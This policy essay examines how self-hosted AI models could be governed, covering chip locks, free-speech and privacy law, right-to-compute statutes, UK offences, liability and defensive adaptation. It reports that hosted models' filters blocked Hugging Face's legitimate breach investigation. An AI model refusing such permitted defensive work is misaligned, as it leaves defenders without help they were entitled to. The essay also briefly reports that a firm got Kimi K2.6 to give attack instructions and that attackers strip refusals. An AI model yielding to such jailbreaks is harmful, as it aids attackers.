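Microsoft controlled most of the Xbox One. According to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*, Chen worked with the company's hardware team and AMD on the design. Microsoft also wrote the system software and ran the online service. Nvidia has fairly similar control over its data-centre chips, because it designs them and writes their firmware and drivers. But customers choose the software that runs on top, and can buy accelerators from other makers. Nvidia has less control over a gaming card, because the card goes into a computer built from many companies' parts.

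Consoles also depend on online services. An Xbox has to prove to Microsoft's servers that it is running approved software, so an owner who tampers with it can lose the ability to play online with friends. A downloaded model can run without contacting a server. Nvidia has some influence over cloud companies, which want its technical support and official partner status, but much less over someone who bought a gaming card to run models offline.

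Updates helped console makers because new games often require the latest system software. They could have some effect on AI chips too, since new AI programs eventually stop supporting old drivers. But the pressure to update would build slowly, and existing models and programs would keep working with existing drivers. Nvidia fixed its mining limit only on newly made cards, so earlier buyers could keep using the faulty driver.

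The law would probably support a model check less than it supports a DVD lock. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and bans trading in tools for breaking them. Someone who runs a model under the permissive MIT licence already has permission to use the weights, so it isn't clear that a model check would protect any copyright except the one in the chip's firmware. American courts have also been reluctant to apply the section to equipment. Anderson mentions an injunction against chips that made rival cartridges work in Lexmark's printers, but an appeals court overturned it in 2004. Congress would probably need to pass a separate ban on bypassing model checks. Section 1201 fits encrypted closed models better, provided courts accept that copyright protects weights.

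Even a clear ban would mainly restrain companies. Biddle and colleagues observed that corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks, whereas DeCSS spread among individuals despite the ban.

Microsoft's developer mode would be hard to replicate on AI chips. Microsoft could let hobbyists install their own programs while protecting its commercial games because the two uses were separate. Researchers and small companies would want permission to run altered models on AI chips, which is what the lock is meant to prevent. Refusing them would give many skilled people a lawful reason to want the lock broken.

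Whether a lock succeeds depends most on how much circumvention it can withstand and still serve its purpose. DVDs were a huge commercial success despite DeCSS because enough people kept buying them. Similarly, a lock on data-centre chips could hinder an operator who needs thousands of them, even if smugglers unlocked a few dozen. But someone making abusive images needs only one graphics card, and millions of people already own cards without such a lock.

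## What are the civil liberties objections?

A government that wanted to control which models people run at home would have to restrict new hardware, monitor how people use the hardware they already own, or limit which weights anyone may publish. Critics object that publishing weights is speech, that monitoring private computation is a search, that people have a right to use their own tools, and that control over computation concentrates power. Each objection applies to only some of these measures.

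### Is publishing weights speech?

If publishing weights counts as speech under the US First Amendment, a rule that makes developers get a licence first is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The main precedents concern software.

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the restrictions were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators then loosened the rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

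Even the withdrawn opinion was narrow. The judges relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the same text electronically. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Since code also makes computers do things, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which a rule passes if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding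 whether the export rules passed.

The government's side did better in the case of Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order to take DeCSS down, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Weights may deserve less protection than any of these programs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. A programmer can learn how Snuffle encrypts a message by reading its code, but nobody can read the 117 billion numbers in gpt-oss-120b that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* goes further, arguing that weights generally express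 nothing. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions even on source code because of what the code does. That is true of the DeCSS case but does not fit Bernstein's well, since he won twice before the court withdrew the second ruling.

Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The article concedes that this is contestable. Weights also have meaning to people, since researchers examine them with software to learn how a model works, and laboratories share them so that others can check their results.

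A separate dispute concerns the text a model produces. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that this text is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative, letting the government decide what AI may output, is clearly worse. Salib replies that speech needs a protected speaker, which an AI model isn't. He thinks the outputs still get the weaker protection that courts give to listening and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers.

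Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule against publishing models with tested, dangerous abilities. A ban on models because of the political views in their output would be much less likely to survive. A ban on Chinese models would fall somewhere between the two, depending on its stated purpose. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because the app could pass Americans' data to China. That reasoning would apply poorly to a downloaded model, which doesn't have to send data to anyone when it runs on the user's own computer.

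In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any regime for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

American law has a precedent for such protections. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and, to ban a film, had to go to court and prove that the ban was justified. Later cases added that officials need definite standards. A weights licence built this way would have a published test for dangerous abilities and a deadline. If officials refused a licence, they would have to justify the refusal before a judge.

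These safeguards would make it harder for officials to refuse a licence out of spite or delay it indefinitely. But they were designed for films, which a court can take out of cinemas if it changes its mind. If a judge mistakenly lets a developer publish weights, nobody can recall them. A licensing law would therefore need deadlines long enough for proper testing, which courts might find harder to accept.

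### What could officials learn from heat, electricity and cloud records?

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and a search of a home normally requires a warrant, which a judge issues only on evidence pointing to a crime. In 1992 federal agents scanned Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon with a thermal camera from a car parked nearby. Part of the building was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the scan was a search, because the agents had used a device not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home.

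In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to scan a home with a thermal imager for heat from marijuana grow lamps. An H100 can give off about as much heat as one of those lamps, so the ruling applies quite directly to someone running a model in a spare room. It may protect people less over time, because it covers technology "not in general public use" and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. Still, a warm wall, like an electricity meter reading, doesn't reveal what the equipment inside is doing.

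The agents had also looked at Kyllo's electricity bills, and courts have generally let police obtain monthly bills without a warrant. Smart meters record much more. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a city-owned utility carried out a search when it recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court allowed this because the city's purpose was to run the grid, but it warned that it might rule differently if police had easier access to the readings.

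Cloud providers' records raise a different issue, because the customer has already given the information to a company. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the Constitution does not protect people's bank records or the telephone numbers they dial. It made an exception in 2018 for Timothy Carpenter, whose phone companies had given the FBI 127 days of his location records. The court reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person's life and that phones create them automatically.

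An invoice for sixteen H200s looks more like a bank record than like the four months of location records in Carpenter. A log of every question a person has asked a model over four months seems closer to those location records, and may be more revealing. Ansari, drawing on work by Bernabei and colleagues, similarly argues that monitoring each query affects the user's privacy in a way that monitoring each training run does not.

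| What officials want | What American law probably requires | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly electricity bill | Usually no warrant | That someone uses a lot of power |
| Detailed smart-meter readings | Probably a warrant, if police want them as evidence | When heavy equipment was running |
| Heat measured from the street | A warrant | That something inside is hot |
| Cloud customer's name, payments and hours of use | Usually a subpoena, which needs less evidence than a warrant | Who rented which chips |
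| Contents of a rented server | A warrant | The model, and any prompts the customer stored |
| Contents of a home computer | A warrant | The model, and any prompts the user stored |

The sources easiest to obtain therefore reveal the least about how someone uses a model. To get a warrant for the others, police need a suspect, and a person who runs a model privately gives them little reason for suspicion until harm comes to light.

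Identity checks at cloud providers would probably survive a challenge, since the Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for banks in 1974. Police access to the records would need limits. In 2015 the court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let officers inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before complying.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so Nvidia can collect readings from customers who install its monitoring software. If Congress required every chip to report what its owner was running, courts would probably treat the reports as government searches. This would be a serious obstacle to monitoring chips in homes, but less so in large commercial data centres, because the government inspects many kinds of business without suspecting each one of a crime.

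### Privacy and proportionality in Europe

European law protects personal data even when a company holds it. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any law that limits privacy must be necessary and proportionate to its aim. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court has since allowed such blanket retention mainly for limited periods, when a country faces a serious threat to national security.

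The court has been more lenient about records that only identify a customer. In 2024 it accepted general retention of internet addresses, even for investigating copyright infringement, provided officials couldn't use them to work out details of people's private lives. A rule that cloud providers must record who rents data-centre chips would therefore be much more likely to survive a legal challenge in Europe than one requiring them to log everyone's prompts.

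In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems and struck down a state law that let an intelligence agency search computers secretly over the internet. Under the ruling, such a search requires evidence of a concrete danger to something especially important, such as human life, and normally a judge's approval. A chip that secretly reported its owner's models, with no evidence against the owner, would be very hard to reconcile with that ruling.

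In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found a Russian order to help decrypt Telegram messages disproportionate because weakening the encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone. A law that forbade cloud companies to offer confidential computing could face the same criticism, since exposing a few criminals' data would also expose hospitals' data.

### Do people have a right to their own tools?

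In a December 2011 talk in Berlin called "The Coming War on General Computation", the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argued for unrestricted computers. He argued that lawmakers can ban a feature of an ordinary machine without changing what the machine is, since a car without a hands-free phone is still a car. But a computer can run any program that someone can write, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the forbidden ones. Engineers can only build a complete computer and add software that detects and blocks forbidden programs. Because that software works against the computer's owner, it has to resist removal and may have to be hidden.

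Doctorow expected other industries and governments to demand restrictions like those copyright holders wanted, as computers took over radio, manufacturing and much else. He granted that some future programs would alarm even him, but thought the restrictions would still fail and leave everyone with spyware.

His technical argument is strong for graphics cards, where a check on models would have to cover all programs to be effective. He was too pessimistic about locks in general, since the Xbox One's lasted twelve years, though people bought that console knowing what it wouldn't run. His argument also barely applies to large clusters, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without installing anything on anybody's computer.

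Some American states have tried to write this objection into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to own and use computational resources on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Government restrictions on private ownership or use of these resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The Act's definition of computational resources includes hardware, software and machine learning, so it covers both a gaming graphics card and a downloaded model.

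The act lists four compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances caused by data-centre buildings.

The deepfake exception covers people who distribute such content, not those who only make it at home. But the list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a restriction meant to prevent, for example, biological attacks. The words "for lawful purposes" also leave ordinary criminal law in place. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), an advocate's survey, says the act requires a shutdown mechanism, but lawmakers replaced that provision with the risk policy before passing the bill.

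This limit on restrictions binds only Montana's state and local governments, and the act doesn't override federal law. It therefore wouldn't block an export rule, a federal identity check for cloud customers, or an act of Congress requiring locks on chips. The act also requires private organisations and individuals to write a risk management policy if they use a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure, but that doesn't affect someone who runs a chatbot at home.

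Other states have moved slowly. The original version of a similar bill in Ohio would protect the development and deployment of computational resources as well as their use and possession, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* records that a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by mid-August. The exception in the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* resembles Montana's general exception in allowing restrictions only for interests of the highest order in protecting the public.

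New Hampshire's bill also based the right on the state constitution's protection of privacy, as New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows. That basis would have suited self-hosting, since people often run models at home to keep their questions private. But the bill did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). South Carolina's bill was in committee in March 2026, and Idaho's failed in committee.

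Supporters of right-to-compute laws want new technology to be presumed legal. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that builders need assurance that states won't ban chips or models in advance merely because they are new or powerful. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* objects that the laws make AI harder to regulate and come at a convenient time for large companies racing to build data centres. The criticism has some force, because Montana's act doesn't distinguish between a hobbyist's computer and a company's ten thousand chips, and a law meant to protect home users could be limited to them.

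### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compare a hash of each photo with hashes of known child abuse images. Apple would be able to examine the matches only after an account had about thirty, and would then report confirmed cases to an American child-protection centre. The company put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

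More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They argued that once phones could search for one kind of image, governments would demand searches for others, such as protest pictures. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the matching program from the phone's software and produced two different images with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning could lead to bulk surveillance.

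A check on models would be more intrusive in some ways than Apple's planned scan of iCloud photos for images of child abuse. Those images are illegal almost everywhere, while most models are legal. Customers could also have avoided the scan by not using iCloud for their photos, but they couldn't avoid a check built into their graphics card. Apple dropped its plan, but it had customers to lose, so its retreat doesn't show that public pressure would stop a law. Abandoning a scan can also harm people. In December 2024, people whose childhood abuse had been photographed sued Apple, arguing that by dropping the plan it had let the images keep circulating.

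### Would control of computation concentrate power?

Anyone who controls access to computing can favour friends and punish critics. Anderson raised this fear about trusted computing, and events in 2026 make it more concrete. The government had already sanctioned Anthropic before the Commerce Department's June order took two of the company's models offline. The digital-rights group EFF calls the sanctions retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models to spy on Americans and develop fully autonomous weapons. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction.

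The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, according to Lawfare. That fits EFF's explanation, although officials may also have worried about the particular jailbreak that apparently prompted the order. Weeks later, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, with the government approving each customer's access, SAN reports. Neither measure was based on a published standard that outsiders could use to check whether officials treated companies alike.

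Companies could also gain power from restrictions on open weights. Farahany, summarising Ho's arguments, notes that some calls for regulation might protect profitable businesses more than the public. Ho also explains that people disagree so sharply because those who worry most about bias want open weights that researchers can audit, while those who worry about catastrophes want closed ones.

Supporters of compute governance reply that leaving computation alone doesn't spread power evenly. A published model is free to everyone, but a company with a hundred thousand chips can do far more with it than a person with one. Rules for large clusters mainly restrain those who already have the most computing power. This reply justifies such rules if they apply equally to everyone and companies can challenge them in court. It doesn't justify requiring a licence for each home computer, because the people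 with the least influence would then depend on the authority that issues licences.

### The case for restrictions

Supporters of tighter control can point out that the law can restrict what people do at home, including which files they keep. People can't legally make explosives or grow dangerous pathogens at home. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state can't punish someone for privately possessing obscene material, but in 1990 it let Ohio ban private possession of child abuse images because the market for them harms children.

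The comparison is weaker for general-purpose weights. An abusive image has no lawful use for an ordinary owner, while a general-purpose model can plan a school timetable as well as write a fraudulent email. The comparison fits better for models specially trained to produce abusive images, or for certain hacking tools. Police also enforce the existing bans by following up tips, purchases and messages. This is slower than inspecting every home, but it doesn't treat everyone as a suspect.

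Misuse also takes away people's liberty. A woman who leaves the internet because strangers keep generating sexual images of her has lost some freedom of speech, and a company's customers lose their privacy when an AI agent steals their records. A major attack could also lead a frightened government to adopt much harsher rules than it would have chosen beforehand. That risk is a good reason to accept modest controls early, provided they would make an attack less likely.

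*The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, leans towards the view that the constitution is "not a suicide pact" where dangerous AI is concerned, and predicts that officials will override, work around or ignore sufficiently unacceptable court rulings. The prediction may be right, but it strengthens the objection about power, because safeguards of the kind Vagle wants offer little protection if officials can set them aside whenever they judge the danger great enough.

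### Which measures the objections affect

| Measure | Speech | Search | Own tools | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties above a training-compute threshold | Weak, unless they block publication | Weak | Weak | Moderate, because large companies can comply more easily |
| Licence to publish weights | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Identity checks for renting hundreds of chips | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak to moderate |
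| Identity checks for renting one chip | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Location checks on data-centre chips | Weak | Weak to moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Home computers that report which models they run | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Home computers that refuse unapproved models | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Prosecuting fraud or hacking | Weak | Weak, if police get warrants | Weak | Weak |

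The ratings are judgements of how strong each objection is, and well-drafted rules could change some of them. For example, a chip that blocked unapproved models without reporting anything would largely avoid the search objection, but its owner would still lose control of the machine. An identity check could do less harm to privacy if providers deleted the documents after checking them and kept only a name. A licence to publish weights would give officials less power over developers if an independent laboratory ran the tests and the results were public.

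## What can law and defence do after a model is running?

The measures that raise the fewest civil liberties objections don't restrict weights or chips, and they don't depend on where the model runs. Prosecutors can charge people for what they do with a model, and courts can order whoever supplied it to pay for the damage. Companies can refuse to sell criminals the other things they need, and likely victims can make themselves harder to attack.

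### Punishing what people do

Fraud and breaking into computers are crimes whether or not the criminal uses a model, so most existing criminal law already applies to self-hosted models. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras argues that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code". He opposes a ban on Chinese open models and wants the government to enforce its laws on credential fraud and stolen trade secrets instead.

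This approach leaves lawful users alone, but it needs a culprit whom police can identify and arrest. Members of an espionage group in China have little to fear from an American prosecutor. Punishment also comes after the harm, which may be tolerable for a stolen password but not for an epidemic. Lawmakers sometimes address this delay by making it a crime to prepare for a harm or to own a tool for causing it.

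### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

The United Kingdom has passed such a law for AI models. Making or possessing AI-generated images of child abuse was already illegal there, but owning a model built to produce them was not. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material, came across a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

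Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a file of weights on a home computer counts. Prosecutors don't have to show that the owner ever produced an image, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

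The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. A general-purpose image model doesn't qualify merely because it can produce abuse images, and according to the factsheet, the offence won't criminalise AI developers. A model whose owner has removed every restriction is a harder case, because it will generate abuse images along with everything else. Prosecutors would probably need evidence of the model's purpose, such as its training images.

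People have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what the file was, or if they received it without asking for it and didn't keep it for long. A download site isn't liable for a model that a user uploads if it didn't know what the model was and removes it promptly on finding out. Ministers can also permit organisations to hold such models for testing.

The offence may not be in force yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72, and the parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as awaiting a start date.

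The law on sexual images of adults is less strict about tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on new offences of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The title doesn't mention possession. Using such a tool at home can still be a crime, because creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence in England and Wales on 6 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The offence applies even if the creator never shows the image to anyone.

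### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse imagery. A company can't escape the ban by releasing its tool under an open-source licence. But the Act doesn't cover personal use, so the ban will mostly affect businesses.

Prosecutors would have to use national criminal law against someone making fake sexual images at home. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise making these images by June 2027, but only if the maker also makes them public. British law goes further on this point.

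American law protects private possession more. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene pictures of children. Relying on the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling on private possession of obscene material, a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home but let the charges of producing them and sending them to a minor go ahead. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

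### How a breach on a private machine comes to light

Investigators found the Wisconsin man because, according to prosecutors, he sent images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported him. Detection usually depends on the offender dealing with someone else. He may share an image, buy a model from a seller whose customer list police later seize, or threaten a victim who goes to the police. Officers who arrest him for something else may also search his computer.

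British rules now in force require certain online services to report detected child abuse content to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

The factsheet also describes searches at the border. Officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying abuse images will be able to make the traveller unlock a phone or laptop. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with a police database of known images. The scan would miss newly generated images, which aren't in the database, and it wouldn't recognise a model. But if the traveller refuses to unlock the device, officers can seize it and copy everything, which could reveal both. In trials, 70% of the 44 devices whose owners agreed to a search produced useful intelligence. The sample is small and may not be typical of travellers.

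Police in England and Wales arrest around 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, a summary of a Guardian report. The head of one investigation unit said officers must concentrate on distributors. This makes sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves out people who make images for themselves.

Statistics have the same gap, because they count videos that somebody circulated. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. A person who downloads a general model, makes images alone and never shares them will probably not be caught. The law can still deter some people and allows police to act when they find a model, but it doesn't help them find one.

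### Who pays for the damage?

Civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm, affects companies more than criminals. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that sells a medical assistant built on an open model can be liable if a defect injures a patient, even if another company trained the model. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a modified model that someone publishes as a hobby.

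This gives companies a good reason to test open models before they build on them. It does much less about deliberate misuse. A fraud victim would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect, not the fraudster's decision, caused the loss. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not money lost to fraud. And if the fraudster ran the model at home, the victim may never learn which model it was.

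Suing the fraudster avoids the question of whether the model was defective, but few individuals could pay for the damage from a large attack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but leaves "non-commercial misuse unaddressed".

### Checking the other things an attacker needs

A model produces only text, images or commands. To do harm, most attackers also need something from a company that has no connection with AI.

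| Harm | What else the attacker needs | Who could refuse or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A way to receive the money | Banks and payment companies |
| Biological attack | Pathogen, materials and equipment | DNA suppliers and laboratories |
| Cyber intrusion | An unrepaired flaw or a stolen password | The target |
| Mass persuasion | Accounts that reach an audience | Social media platforms |
| Abusive images kept at home | Nothing | Usually nobody |

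Controls on physical inputs have worked before. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Synthetic DNA could be a similar bottleneck for some biological attacks. Researchers order it online, and suppliers can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the buyer got advice from a private model, a hosted one or a textbook.

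The United States has never made this screening compulsory for every supplier. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the White House wrote a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

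Voluntary screening has failed some tests. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A Microsoft-led study published in October 2025 used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team tested this only on computers, without making any of the proteins.

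Screening has other gaps that better software wouldn't close. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. Screening also doesn't stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer. It would still stop many novices, who are most likely to need a model's help.

### Repairing software before attackers arrive

For cyber intrusions, the target is usually the best place to intervene, because an attacker's model can't exploit a flaw that the owner has fixed. But it is hard to get everyone to install a fix. In March 2017 Microsoft published one for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

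A software fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one, and AI makes defence harder by speeding up that comparison. Defenders can also use models to find flaws first and to write and test repairs. But even if a model writes a repair quickly, a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer's approval before updating a scanner.

Defenders can also watch for attacks in progress. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for "defensive AI" that learns what normal activity on a system looks like, flags anything unusual and contains it, sometimes before people notice. This is useful, but when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 99% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments would raise about 11,000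 alarms a day, about 10,000 of them false. Bank staff could check these by texting the customers, but false alarms would do much more harm in a hospital if each one shut down its network.

### Do defenders need open models?

When hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in, the company ran an open-weight model on its own systems. The Atlantic Council article says this model was Chinese. A host's filter can't easily determine from a single request whether someone studying malicious code is the attacker or the victim. Running the model privately also avoided sharing the evidence with another company. Such evidence can include passwords and customers' data.

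This is strong evidence that filters can fail defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because a host could approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. That would suit a large bank with a security department, but a small company might not think of applying until after a break-in. A downloaded model also keeps working if the host suspends access, as Anthropic had to do with two models that June.

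The same freedom helps attackers, who can remove a model's refusals or get around them. The AI security company Mindgard told CBS News that it had got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to give instructions for attacks, and that Moonshot hadn't replied to its warning. Defenders should therefore assume that an attacker's model will never refuse.

### The adaptation argument

If a dangerous capability will eventually reach everyone, the time before it does can be spent preparing. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". They take people's access to the model as given and distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For fraud, these might be a criminal penalty, a bank's delay on unusual transfers and a refund. Lennart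 Heim, one of the paper's five authors, has also written much of the case for compute governance, so the two approaches are compatible.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of capability. Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, but a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner argues that to keep such a capability from terrorists indefinitely, a government would have to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including people's own. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough soil came under suspicion.

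She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between the moment when experts can clearly foresee a capability and the moment when it becomes widely available:

time to adapt = advance warning + delay before open models catch up

Suppose testers foresee a new hacking skill six months before the first closed model has it, and open models gain it five months after that. Defenders then have 11 months to make repairs. If they need a year, they will finish a month late unless testers warn them earlier or developers hold back the weights for longer. Toner supports both, including "limited, targeted" efforts to slow the spread.

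The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical view of export controls. It predicts that AI security will come to resemble fraud prevention, in which companies keep adjusting their defences but never eliminate the problem.

### Months of warning and years of work

Toner wrote that a capability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip. Epoch AI later estimated 6 to 12 months for a gaming card. On cyber skills, the best open models of any size trail by four to seven months. Some defences can be put in place in that time, but many can't.

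| Defence | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing repair | Windows before WannaCry, 2017 | Many owners hadn't done it after 59 days |
| Developing a vaccine | Covid-19, from genetic sequence to first British approval | About 11 months |
| Creating a criminal offence | Britain's ban on abuse-image generators | 14 months in Parliament, and not in force four months later |

Scientists developed the vaccine faster than any before it, which is encouraging in some ways, but millions of people had caught the disease by then, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Work on a defence against a particular pathogen can't begin until somebody identifies it, so a longer buffer would not help much. Toner's suggestions for preparations that work against many pathogens and can begin now include stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antivirals and better disease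 monitoring, though she says she isn't an expert and offers them only as a sketch.

Governments also have to use the time. In spring 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. That spring the United States put its main DNA-screening framework under revision, then missed its own deadline for a new one. The British offence was also slow. In March 2023 the IWF found a guide to making abuse images with a popular AI model, and Parliament passed the ban more than three years later.

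The argument also fits images poorly because a person can't install a fix that stops strangers from generating pictures of her. Removing the pictures quickly and punishing those who make them can limit the damage, but only after the pictures have been made.

Adaptation looks most promising for software that somebody maintains, because the owner can install a fix within days and the defender may have a better model than the attacker for a few months. Toner accepts part of this reasoning but warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, without giving defenders time to prepare. She also doubts that adaptation would succeed if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived at once.
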